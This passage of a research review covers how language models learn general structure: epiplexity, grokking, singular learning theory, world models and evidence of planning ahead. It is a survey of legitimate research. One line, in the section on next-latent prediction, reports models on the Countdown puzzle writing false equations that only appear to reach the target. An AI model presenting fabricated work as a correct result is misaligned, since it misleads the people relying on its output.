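Finzi and colleagues also used the student-and-teacher method to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their information was unpredictable pixel detail. In all three, structure was a tiny part of the total information. Qiu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, also found far more learnable structure in text than in images.

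This may help explain why training on text leads to broad abilities, but the comparison depends on how researchers divide the data into tokens. Here a token was one character of text or one pixel of an image, and there is no obvious reason to treat these as equal amounts of data. When Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws to estimate epiplexity for a trillion tokens, language again had the highest value. However, images had much higher epiplexity when tokens stood for larger visual features instead of single pixels.

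The estimate for language also used the original Chinchilla constants. In the limit of unlimited computation, the corrected constants would lower the estimate by at least a fifth.

### More structure and better transfer

If networks store reusable structure, data with higher epiplexity might prepare them better for new tasks. Finzi and colleagues stress that it need not, because epiplexity counts all structure equally, whether or not a later task can use it. A model could gain the same number of bits from irregular verbs, chess openings or characters' motives. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity describes how much structure is available in principle, independently of how learning proceeds. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which studies an approximation to epiplexity as a training objective, similarly concludes that a criterion for extracting structure doesn't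 necessarily make that structure useful.

The original evidence from language was thin. Finzi and colleagues re-examined ADO, a method that adjusts the mixture of training text in favour of sources whose loss is falling quickly. ADO had already improved scores on later tasks, and they found that it also selected data with higher epiplexity. But choosing data whose loss falls quickly is close to choosing data with a large area under the loss curve, and ADO could have improved the scores for other reasons.

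Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) wrote the main follow-up on transfer, *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Two of them also worked on the original paper, so this is not an independent replication. They called the link between epiplexity and transfer "largely untested" and tested it by training a separate small model on each of five kinds of text, including web pages, computer code and Wikipedia. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' average benchmark scores, but with only five data points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.99.

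They also developed a method that chooses training data by predicted gain in epiplexity. It approximates the loss-curve estimate, which is itself an approximation. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks over three training runs.

| Model size | No selection | ADO | Selection by epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

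The improvement over no selection is small but consistent on average. At the smaller size, the method performs practically the same as ADO, which doesn't calculate epiplexity.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained a text generator to produce data with high epiplexity, then trained a copy of GPT-2 on its output. After fine-tuning on a set of language tasks, the model averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for a copy that had not been trained on the generated text. But text from an unmodified generator raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain did not depend on maximising epiplexity. Su and colleagues call these results preliminary.

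None of these tests measures planning, causal reasoning or agent modelling separately. The ten benchmarks include school science, common sense, social bias and guessing the last word of a passage, and a model could raise its average by knowing more facts. To connect epiplexity with agent modelling, for example, researchers could compare a set of stories in which predicting a character's actions depends on what that character knows with an otherwise identical set in which it doesn't. They would then need to check whether the extra structure a model learned from the first set included a representation of the character's knowledge.

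## Why training may find general rules, and when it settles for shortcuts

A network could predict a character's actions by representing what she knows, or it could reach nearly the same loss by learning enough special cases. Which one it learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers have attributed this bias to limited capacity, varied data, the speed at which training finds each solution, and the geometry of the loss.

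### Equal loss, unequal ability

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks with the same loss have the same abilities. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar, so they knew the true probabilities and could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained transformers to fill in missing words, a slightly different task from next-token prediction, and then used linear probes to identify hidden grammatical categories from the activations.

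One network was trained normally, and another was trained with an extra term designed to hurt its later performance without raising its loss. For a third comparison, the researchers gave the probe only the true word probabilities, as if a network had stored only a perfect table of answers.

| What the probe received | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations after ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
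| Activations after sabotaged training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True probabilities only | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The sabotaged network's loss is 0.010 above the minimum and the normally trained network's is 0.008, so the sabotaged network's excess is a quarter larger, although the two losses look equal. That difference might explain part of the gap between the networks. It can't explain the last row, where perfect predictions gave the worst results. So the normally trained network had learned something about the grammar that a linear probe couldn't find in its predictions alone.

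The loss also can't measure how a model behaves on text that never occurs in training. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings obey two rules, that the numbers match and that no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the model prompts that broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still added enough b's to make the numbers match. It did 43.7% of the time, compared with zero before training. Two other models, one trained further to encourage this behaviour and one to discourage it, reached the same test loss but had very different success rates.

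Nothing in the training strings determines the right way to continue "abaa", so the 43.7% must come from inductive bias. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, because even unlimited data would not reveal which model is right.

Real text includes almost everything at least occasionally, but the problem remains in a weaker form because mistakes on very rare prompts barely raise the average loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for the artificial documents that Xie and colleagues used to explain in-context learning. They show that a model can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution and still give the wrong answer after a long enough list of examples. They do not show that training would produce such a model.

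### More tasks than a network can conveniently memorise

Variety in the training data can make a general method easier to learn than a list of special cases. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a transformer trained on sequences of up to 16 input-output pairs. In each sequence, a hidden linear rule with eight coefficients, plus some noise, determined the output for each input. The transformer had to predict each output from the earlier pairs. The researchers drew a fixed set of rules at random and used only those in training.

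The network could memorise the rules in the set and work out which of them fitted the sequence. It could also use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the coefficients from the pairs and works for any rule. For any finite set of rules, memorising gives a lower training loss, so a network that minimised that loss perfectly would always memorise.

With up to about 64 rules, the networks memorised them and failed on new ones. With more rules, they moved towards ridge regression, the general method. In the main experiment, the behaviour changed permanently somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. More training data with the same rules pushed the network towards memorising them below that threshold and towards the general method above it. Above the threshold, the network solved new problems almost as well as possible, although its training loss was slightly higher than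 memorising would have given.

Networks with more or wider layers also needed more rules before they generalised, while stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, reduced that number. This suggests that networks generalise partly because they can't easily store the alternatives.

The threshold doesn't carry over to other settings. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used a similar task with a different transformer and found the change between 128 and 362 rules. They also confirmed that generalisation can be temporary. With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it as they memorised the training rules, so a test halfway through training would have shown a general ability that the finished networks lacked.

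Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same pattern in three kinds of task. In one, the network saw balls drawn from an urn and predicted the colour of the next. It could compare the draws with urns from its training, or count the colours so far. The researchers modelled each network as a weighted mixture of a memorising and a generalising predictor, with weights that depended on each predictor's loss and complexity. With only three fitted parameters, the model closely matched the networks' predictions throughout training, including under conditions not used for fitting. However, it assumes that training favours simple solutions, so it can't explain why.

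Internet text is extremely varied, which should help a model learn abilities that many different texts require. The variety may help much less with an inference that nearly always appears in the same few forms, because a model can easily memorise those forms.

### Grokking and the race to memorise

Sometimes a network memorises first and generalises much later, a pattern called grokking. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks answered every training problem correctly but failed on new ones until, after much more training, they suddenly began to get those right too. Nanda and colleagues examined one such network in 2023 and found that it had learned a general method based on waves of different frequencies.

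Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that whether a network generalises without delay depends on learning speed as well as on whether the network is too small to memorise its training data. They trained transformers on half of all division problems modulo a prime. For the prime 113, that is 6,328 problems. They estimated that a network can store 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters would be enough to store all the answers. Networks somewhat larger than this still generalised without delay.

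To see why, the researchers measured how long each network needed to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information:

passes through the data ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f)

Here f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. A network with twice the necessary capacity needs about 3,100 passes to memorise them, while one with ten times the capacity needs only 37. Larger networks also learn the general method faster, but that time falls less steeply with size. Small networks therefore find the general method before they finish memorising, while large ones memorise first. The size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, though it was consistently off. The fitted formulas also predicted that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168, and none did for the two largest primes tested, 197 and 199.

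Training makes few passes through far more text than a language model could store, so the model has much less opportunity to memorise everything first. But this argument, like the one from compression, only counts against memorising individual answers. A shortcut that works for thousands of passages may still be quicker to learn than the general rule.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, makes precise the idea that learning tends to find simple solutions. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same predictions, and the theory counts a solution as simple if many nearby settings are almost as good.

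If a model has two weights, a and b, and its excess loss is a² + b², the settings with an excess below some small limit ε form a circle whose area is proportional to ε. If the excess loss is only a², b doesn't matter, and the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε. Making the limit 100 times stricter shrinks the circle's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the circle and 1/2 for the strip, and a lower λ means a simpler solution.

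A Bayesian learner would assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights and update it with each training example. The probability near a given solution is then approximately e^(−F), where:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of samples and L is the solution's average loss. Learning favors the solution with the lower F. Suppose we compare a general but slightly inaccurate rule with a more complex solution whose λ is 50 higher and whose L is 0.001 lower.

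| Samples | Gain from lower loss (0.001 n) | Cost of complexity (50 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 |
| 671,000 | 671 | 671 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 806 |

The complex solution wins only after about 670,000 samples. This matches the behaviour of Carroll and colleagues' networks, which first approached ridge regression and then memorised the rules. The team also estimated λ for the trained networks. As expected, it rose with the number of memorised rules, though it stopped rising above 32.

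Applied to a language model, the formula implies only a weak preference for simplicity. In the earlier example, the inference that determines one token in 1,000 lowered the average loss by 0.0013 nats. If each of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens counted as an independent sample, that gain would justify raising λ by up to 65 million. This is a good reason to expect a Bayesian learner to learn the inference, but the learner would also accept a collection of special cases that raised λ by up to 65 million if they were equally accurate. At this scale, λ mainly affects the choice between solutions with almost exactly the same loss.

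The formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) accepts that the theory isn't exact for gradient descent, but cites work by Khan and Rue that derives both gradient descent and Bayesian inference from a single Bayesian update rule. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that after long training with reasonable settings, the weights found by gradient descent are distributed much like a posterior adjusted for which regions gradient descent can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that a version of gradient descent with added noise drifts towards more degenerate solutions, which the theory counts as simple.

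The experiments also show where the analogy fails. The formula implies that a more accurate solution must eventually win, but above the diversity threshold, networks kept using ridge regression until training ended, and Carroll and colleagues don't know why. Grokking doesn't fit the analogy either, because the network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one while n stays fixed. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses λ only to determine which solution a Bayesian would prefer, and treats the timing of the switch as a separate question about optimisation.

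Critics also doubt that a low λ means "simple" in the ordinary sense. In the online debate *my criticism of singular learning theory*, a critic arranges a model's parameters so that an intuitively complicated polynomial has a lower λ than a simple one. Supporters reply that the example is artificial, and the critic agrees, but it shows that the theory can't explain generalisation without further facts about neural networks. One defender concedes that the theory has not yet explained why neural networks generalise well on natural data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that the formula's errors may be enormous for large networks with finite data.

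Liu and colleagues proved that, among solutions with the minimum loss, gradient descent with very small steps drifts towards flatter ones, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. The drift comes from randomness in the choice of training examples, and it continues even at the minimum because text stays unpredictable and individual examples keep pulling the weights in different directions. In their experiments, the loss curved more than twice as sharply around the sabotaged network's weights as around the normal network's, and the sabotaged network scored 50.2% on a third grammar task, compared with 55.7% for the normal one. The proof assumes that the best solutions form one smooth, connected surface, which nobody has shown for a large language model.

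### Board games, street maps and orbits

Researchers can most easily study whether this bias leads to world models, meaning internal models of the situation and how it changes, where the correct model is known, as in the board game Othello. Each move in Othello flips some of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole game so far. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules, and reported in 2023 that probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When they edited the activations to flip a disc, the predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board. Nanda then found that linear probes were enough if they classified discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

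This is strong evidence that the network represents the board and uses the representation to choose moves. But it doesn't show that the network follows the rules of Othello to update the board, or that its representation is correct in unusual positions.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) looked for such inconsistencies in transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns. Two routes that lead to the same junction should allow the same continuations, but the models often treated them differently. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets that don't exist and couldn't be built. The models also performed badly when journeys included detours. A model trained on random journeys had a more accurate map than models trained on efficient routes, probably because its training data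 contained a wider variety of turns. This fits the diversity results and suggests that the incoherent maps came partly from the data.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted their positions accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law. The formulas that best described its answers also changed from one sample of solar systems to another. One reason may be that a planet's past positions largely determine its path, so a network can extend the curve without calculating any force. Using Newton's law would then have done little to improve its predictions on the training data, though the law is more useful for new questions, such as what would happen if the star were heavier.

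The same team found that networks trained on Othello tended to keep only as much information about the board as they needed to find the legal next moves. *The implicit geometry of language* (Zhao, 2025) offers a possible reason. Zhao proved that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, gradient descent leads the network to represent contexts with the same set of possible next tokens as vectors pointing in the same direction. The network would then represent two boards with the same legal moves alike, even if they lead to different games. According to the theory of belief states, an ideal predictor would have to distinguish these boards, but training encourages this only through the prediction of later tokens.

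A network may also produce good answers without any single rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al.) examined how several language models do arithmetic and found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range. Together these patterns usually pick out the right number, though none does so alone. The small networks that grokked modular arithmetic had learned one general method, so a network that does arithmetic well may be using either kind of solution.

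*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares two kinds of network that draw the same picture. One was evolved over many generations as people chose images they liked, and the other was trained by gradient descent to copy the result. In some evolved networks, changing one weight altered a meaningful feature, such as how far a mouth was open. In the trained copies, similar changes distorted the picture in unrelated ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copies' representations fractured and entangled, and suspect that large language models have them too. This is still speculation, because each network in the study learned only one picture, so its data had no variety to push it towards reusable parts.

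Transformers can learn complete world models under favourable conditions. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on sequences of actions from five standard planning problems, with each sequence labelled as possible or impossible. STRIPS is a classic way to describe such problems: each action requires certain facts to be true and makes others true or false. The training data left out these facts, but the researchers could still extract models accurate enough for ordinary planning software to solve problems with new starting points and goals.

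The type of attention made a large difference. Suppose someone opens a door, later closes it, and then tries to walk through. Only the most recent action on the door matters. Ordinary attention can divide its weight between the two, whereas "stick-breaking" attention reduces the weight of any match that has a later one:

weight of step j = match at j × product of (1 − match at k), over all steps k between j and now

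If both actions match perfectly, closing the door gets a weight of 1 and opening it gets 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Transformers with this attention worked on sequences much longer than those in training, but standard transformers did not. Another architecture, with the structure of STRIPS built in, was harder to train and needed more data. So it is not enough for an architecture to be able to represent the right rule if gradient descent has trouble finding that rule.

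### Does prediction force a world model?

Sutskever's view is that a network which predicts text accurately enough must learn about the world that produced it. The case for this is strongest when the network predicts well in every situation. It would then have to be right after every detour and on every Othello board, so it would need something that works like the correct map or board. Some theorems about competent agents support a similar conclusion. Vafa's models were accurate only on the sort of data they had trained on, so their failures don't refute this argument, but they do show that near-perfect prediction of ordinary data doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the correct map or board.

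Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known sceptic of relying on scaling alone. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the news site Transformer quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable detail. He would combine it with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. A robot using one version of JEPA moved unfamiliar objects as instructed.

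The street and orbit results give some support to LeCun's position, as does the fact that nobody learns to drive from books alone. But Othello and the planning problems show that predicting sequences of symbols can produce a usable world model, so the objective is not the obstacle. As Transformer also reports, there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. It is still unclear how adequate a model text can supply, because text leaves out much of what people learn by seeing and touching.

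Changing what a network predicts would not remove non-identifiability either. A network that predicts summaries of videos could rely on shortcuts that work for every video it has seen. LeCun's proposal to let systems act addresses this more directly, because a system that can choose its actions can create the unusual cases in which a shortcut and the correct rule give different predictions.

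## Planning ahead under a loss that scores one token at a time

A loss that scores one token at a time can still reward a network for looking ahead. People often choose a word because of what they intend to write after it, so a model that anticipates the later words can predict the earlier one better.

### How later tokens shape earlier computation

When a transformer predicts a token, it uses attention to draw on vectors it computed at earlier positions. If the prediction is poor, gradient descent adjusts the weights partly according to how they affected those vectors. Suppose a story mentions a character's year of birth and gives her age thirty tokens later. Errors in predicting the age push the weights towards starting the calculation at the year, even if this doesn't help predict the token right after the year.

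Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this precise by imagining that each position has its own copy of the weights. The gradient is then a sum over pairs of positions:

gradient = Σ (effect of the weights at position i on the loss at position j), over all i ≤ j

The terms with i = j train each position to make its own prediction, and the terms with i < j train it to help with later predictions.

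Looking ahead can also help with the very next token. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the writer needs "an" because of "accountant". A model that works out the noun in time can predict the article better, so the loss on the article rewards it directly. More generally, the best forecast of the next word averages over where the text might be heading:

P(next word) = Σ P(next word | ending) × P(ending), over all possible endings

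These probabilities also depend on the text so far. Suppose a line of verse will end in "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and in "habit" with probability 0.4. If the next word is "like" in half of the lines that end in "rabbit" and a tenth of those that end in "habit", the best forecast for "like" is 0.34. Once "like" appears, the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.3/0.34, or about 0.88. A model that sampled each word from such perfect forecasts would write lines as coherent as those of a poet who chose the ending first, even though the model would commit to an ending only gradually.

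Such lines alone would not show planning, though, since a network could also learn the forecasts from common sequences of words.

### Preparation and useful by-products

A vector that helps with one prediction may also be useful later, even if no later error shaped it. Recognising that a passage is about medicine, for instance, helps predict the next word and most of the words after it. Wu and colleagues call such by-products "breadcrumbs" and work that serves only later tokens "pre-caching". To tell them apart, they trained "myopic" models using only the terms with i = j. Later positions in these models could still use the earlier vectors, but their errors could not change how the network computed them. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching helps.

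"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" first tests transformers on a task that heavily rewards pre-caching. The input is a series of random numbers. With probability p, the right answer at a position is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers, and otherwise it is the current number. A small network can do this by computing the sine of each number as it arrives and adding up the results later. The ordinary two-layer transformers seem to have learned this method, since probes found the sines in their activations. Their loss, divided by p, was between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic models. Always answering zero would score 1.26. The ordinary network computed the sines even when p was 0.01, though each had a roughly 90% chance of never being needed.

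On ordinary text the effect was much smaller. A model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version given only the current token reached 5.33, so the myopic model got 94% of the benefit of context from by-products alone. Another model read the vectors for earlier tokens from the finished ordinary network and used all of its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens had raised the ordinary network's loss on its current predictions by only about 0.02 nats.

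Wu and colleagues conclude that small language models do little pre-caching. However, a gap of 0.12 nats is about 90 times the loss reduction in the earlier example, where an inference decides one token in 1,000. The gap is therefore consistent with many rare but important cases of preparation. The training passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation over longer distances.

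The gap grew with model size across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had ordinary pretraining before the myopic training, so some of the growth might come from larger models having more to relearn.

Pre-caching also doesn't require planning, since a model can compute a sine early without representing a future outcome. And when a model anticipates "accountant" in order to write "an", the planning improves its current prediction, so myopic training rewards it too. The gap in loss therefore includes a lot of preparation that isn't planning and leaves out some planning.

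### Rhymes chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. A transcoder is an extra network that imitates part of a model using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it and the words it makes more likely.

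The team gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the second line had to both rhyme and make sense. If a model wrote a sensible line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, there might be no rhyming word that fit.

In Haiku, however, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. They could also change the ending by suppressing one word's features and injecting another's. The same interventions had no effect at other positions.

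This meets the definition of planning used here, and the two candidates fit the idea of a forecast that averages over several endings.

However, the plan covered only one short line, and Haiku may not have learned to plan from prediction alone, since it had also been through post-training. The features come from a network that only approximates Haiku, but the edits were made to Haiku itself, so the plan is unlikely to be an artefact of the approximation.

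### Looking for plans in smaller models

Two later studies defined explicit tests for planning and applied them to openly available models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as a plan for a later token only if it passes two tests. First, the feature must promote that token. Second, suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the planned token from the output. If a feature matters only just before the model writes the token, they call the process improvisation.

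Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features passed both tests. The features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined information about the sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". So two models can both write acceptable rhymes even when only one of them plans.

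The same Gemma model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to write code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element. Python numbers elements from zero, so the code had to refer to the second element as 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was predicting a comma. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In another task, suppressing a feature for "sort" led the model to start a different program, which also failed.

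Some of these examples are less convincing. In the sorting task, the earliest feature was in the network's first layer, which has had only one round of attention to gather context. The same was true in a task about a mathematical formula, where the feature for a later "2" was already active at the word "find" in the instructions. Such an early feature may reflect a simple association between words, and suppressing it could disrupt the output even if the network had no plan.

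Nainani and colleagues also compared the post-trained Gemma with its base model. On tasks that the post-trained model solved, the base model handled the improvised parts just as reliably but did worse on the parts that involved planning. The base model still planned, so pretraining supplied at least some of the ability and post-training improved it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which shares an author with the Haiku study, tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It distinguishes forward planning, where an early representation causes the model to write a particular word later, from backward planning, where the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to that word. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. This is only forward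 planning, because the word in between, "is", would be the same whatever the capital was.

The simplest task was choosing between "a" and "an". All the models usually predicted "a" when it was right, but the two smallest never predicted "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time. In a similar task, smaller models could compute that one dog was left but did not match the verb to that answer, writing "there are 1 dog".

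Features for the planned noun activated other features that promoted the right article. Switching the noun features off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many errors, even in models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features did not help. The interventions barely affected "a", presumably because it is the default and needs no plan.

Rhymes were harder. The largest model found a perfect rhyme for about 60% of 985 opening lines. Unlike Haiku, it began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detected the approaching line break caused attention to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

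The researchers then replaced the features for one sound with those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The words before the rhyme often changed too, but they led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning. This is weaker evidence against planning than it looks, because many words share a sound, and a model that has planned only the sound would rarely need to change the rest of the line.

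In a minority of couplets, the larger models also had features for a particular word shortly before they wrote it, such as "night" before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen added such features while a model continued a children's story, the model sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, and larger models did so more often. They conclude that models learn to plan case by case, starting with cases that are common and reduce the loss most. *What's the plan?* (2026) also compares several language models and reports planning circuits that resemble Haiku's, so the ability is probably not unique to Claude.

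### A simple task that prediction fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a task where next-token training fails even though the solution is easy. It uses star graphs, in which several arms lead out from a central point. Each point has a random number, and the model sees the connections in random order:

- one arm runs 12 → 83 → 5 → 47
- the other runs 12 → 30 → 66 → 9

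If the model has to go from 12 to 47, it should write 12, 83, 5, 47. The easy method is to work backwards, since only 5 leads to 47 and only 83 leads to 5.

With teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier steps while it learns to predict each later one. Once it has seen 83, it can find 5 by looking up the connection that starts at 83, without considering the goal. The model soon learns this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The shortcut doesn't work for the first step out of the centre, because several connections start there.

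After the model has learned the shortcut, only that first step still produces useful errors. Getting it right requires several backward look-ups in a row, and a single mistake leaves the answer no better than a guess. If there were ten possible operations at each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations might reduce the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

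The researchers trained several models on 200,000 graphs, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The models fit the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with d arms, they found the right path only about 1/d of the time. When given a random first step, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it was the wrong one.

A model that guesses among five arms has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, on the first step, whereas one that solved the problem would have none. The loss therefore rewards planning here, but gradient descent doesn't find the solution. This is a different problem from the better-known one, which LeCun has raised, that small errors accumulate as a model writes. That argument assumes the model has learned to predict each token well, but on star graphs the model never learns to predict the first one.

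Training the models to write the path backwards solved the problem, even though they still learned by next-token prediction with teacher forcing. As with the chess games in two orders, what a network learns depends on the order in which the text presents information. The researchers also tried hiding the correct path behind dummy tokens during training, so the models could not copy from it. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes this inconsistency but still counts the successes as evidence that teacher forcing is the cause.

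### Changing what the network predicts

One remedy is multi-token prediction, in which the network predicts several future tokens from the same position. With k predictions, the loss at position t is:

loss = −(1/k) × Σ log P_m(token at t + m | text up to t), for m from 1 to k

Each P_m comes from a separate output layer, or head, on top of the shared network. The network still receives the true earlier text as input, but it must now predict some tokens without the ones immediately before them.

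*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why multi-token prediction helps by analysing a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest star graph, where a path consists of the start, one middle point and the goal. To predict the middle point, the first layer has to find the goal and the second has to find the point that leads to it. With next-token training, the two layers get a single error signal, and improving one helps little until the other works. With multi-token training, a second head reads directly from the first layer and has to predict the goal, so the first layer gets its own signal to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the point that leads there. The team found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer trained on larger graphs.

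With two arms and paths of five points, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. To test whether this gain came only from removing the shortcut, Huang and colleagues also used a tree that branches at every point, so earlier steps no longer reveal the next one. Ordinary training then began to work and improved with more data or larger models, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis. But multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so it must do more than remove the shortcut.

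Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, keep the next-token loss but add another task. A small extra network sees the transformer's final vector at one position and the token that comes next, and must predict the transformer's final vector at the next position. The total loss is:

loss = next-token loss + a × error in the predicted vector + b × KL divergence between the forecasts from the true and predicted vectors

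The settings a and b control how much each extra term counts. The extra network doesn't receive the earlier text, so the current vector has to contain any information from that text needed to predict the next vector. The same applies to each later vector, so training pushes information about later tokens back through the sequence. Each update treats the true next vector as a fixed target, because otherwise the transformer could lower the error by making its vectors easy to predict but uninformative. Teoh and colleagues prove that perfect performance on both tasks would make each vector contain a full belief state, which next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee in a transformer.

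They reached nearly 100% accuracy on star graphs with up to seven arms, using only 200,000 training graphs. None of the alternatives they tested, including multi-token prediction, managed this on all three kinds of graph. The table shows results from both studies, in percent, using each method's best setting.

| Task | Study | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star graph with two arms | Huang and colleagues | 50 | 100 | not tested |
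| 3-SAT (finding values that satisfy a logical formula) | Huang and colleagues | 10.4 | 87.5 | not tested |
| Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | Huang and colleagues | 60.3 | 64.9 | not tested |
| Countdown | Teoh and colleagues | 33.1 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| Average of eight language benchmarks | Teoh and colleagues | 58.8 | 58.7 | 59.2 |

The two Countdown experiments used different set-ups, so their scores are not comparable. In Teoh and colleagues' experiments, most arithmetic errors came in the last equation. A model that had chosen badly in earlier steps could no longer reach the target, so it wrote a false equation that appeared to reach it. Both new objectives also helped models handle detours on taxi routes in Manhattan, where Vafa's models had learned incoherent maps. The share of valid journeys rose from 85% to 95%.

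The gains nearly vanish on ordinary language. The models in the last row had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. Next-latent prediction raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points at the better of its two settings and not at all at the other, and both new objectives made next-token predictions slightly worse. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, so they would probably miss an improvement in planning. But the results are no evidence that the large gains on puzzles carry over to prose.

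### How far ahead the plans reach

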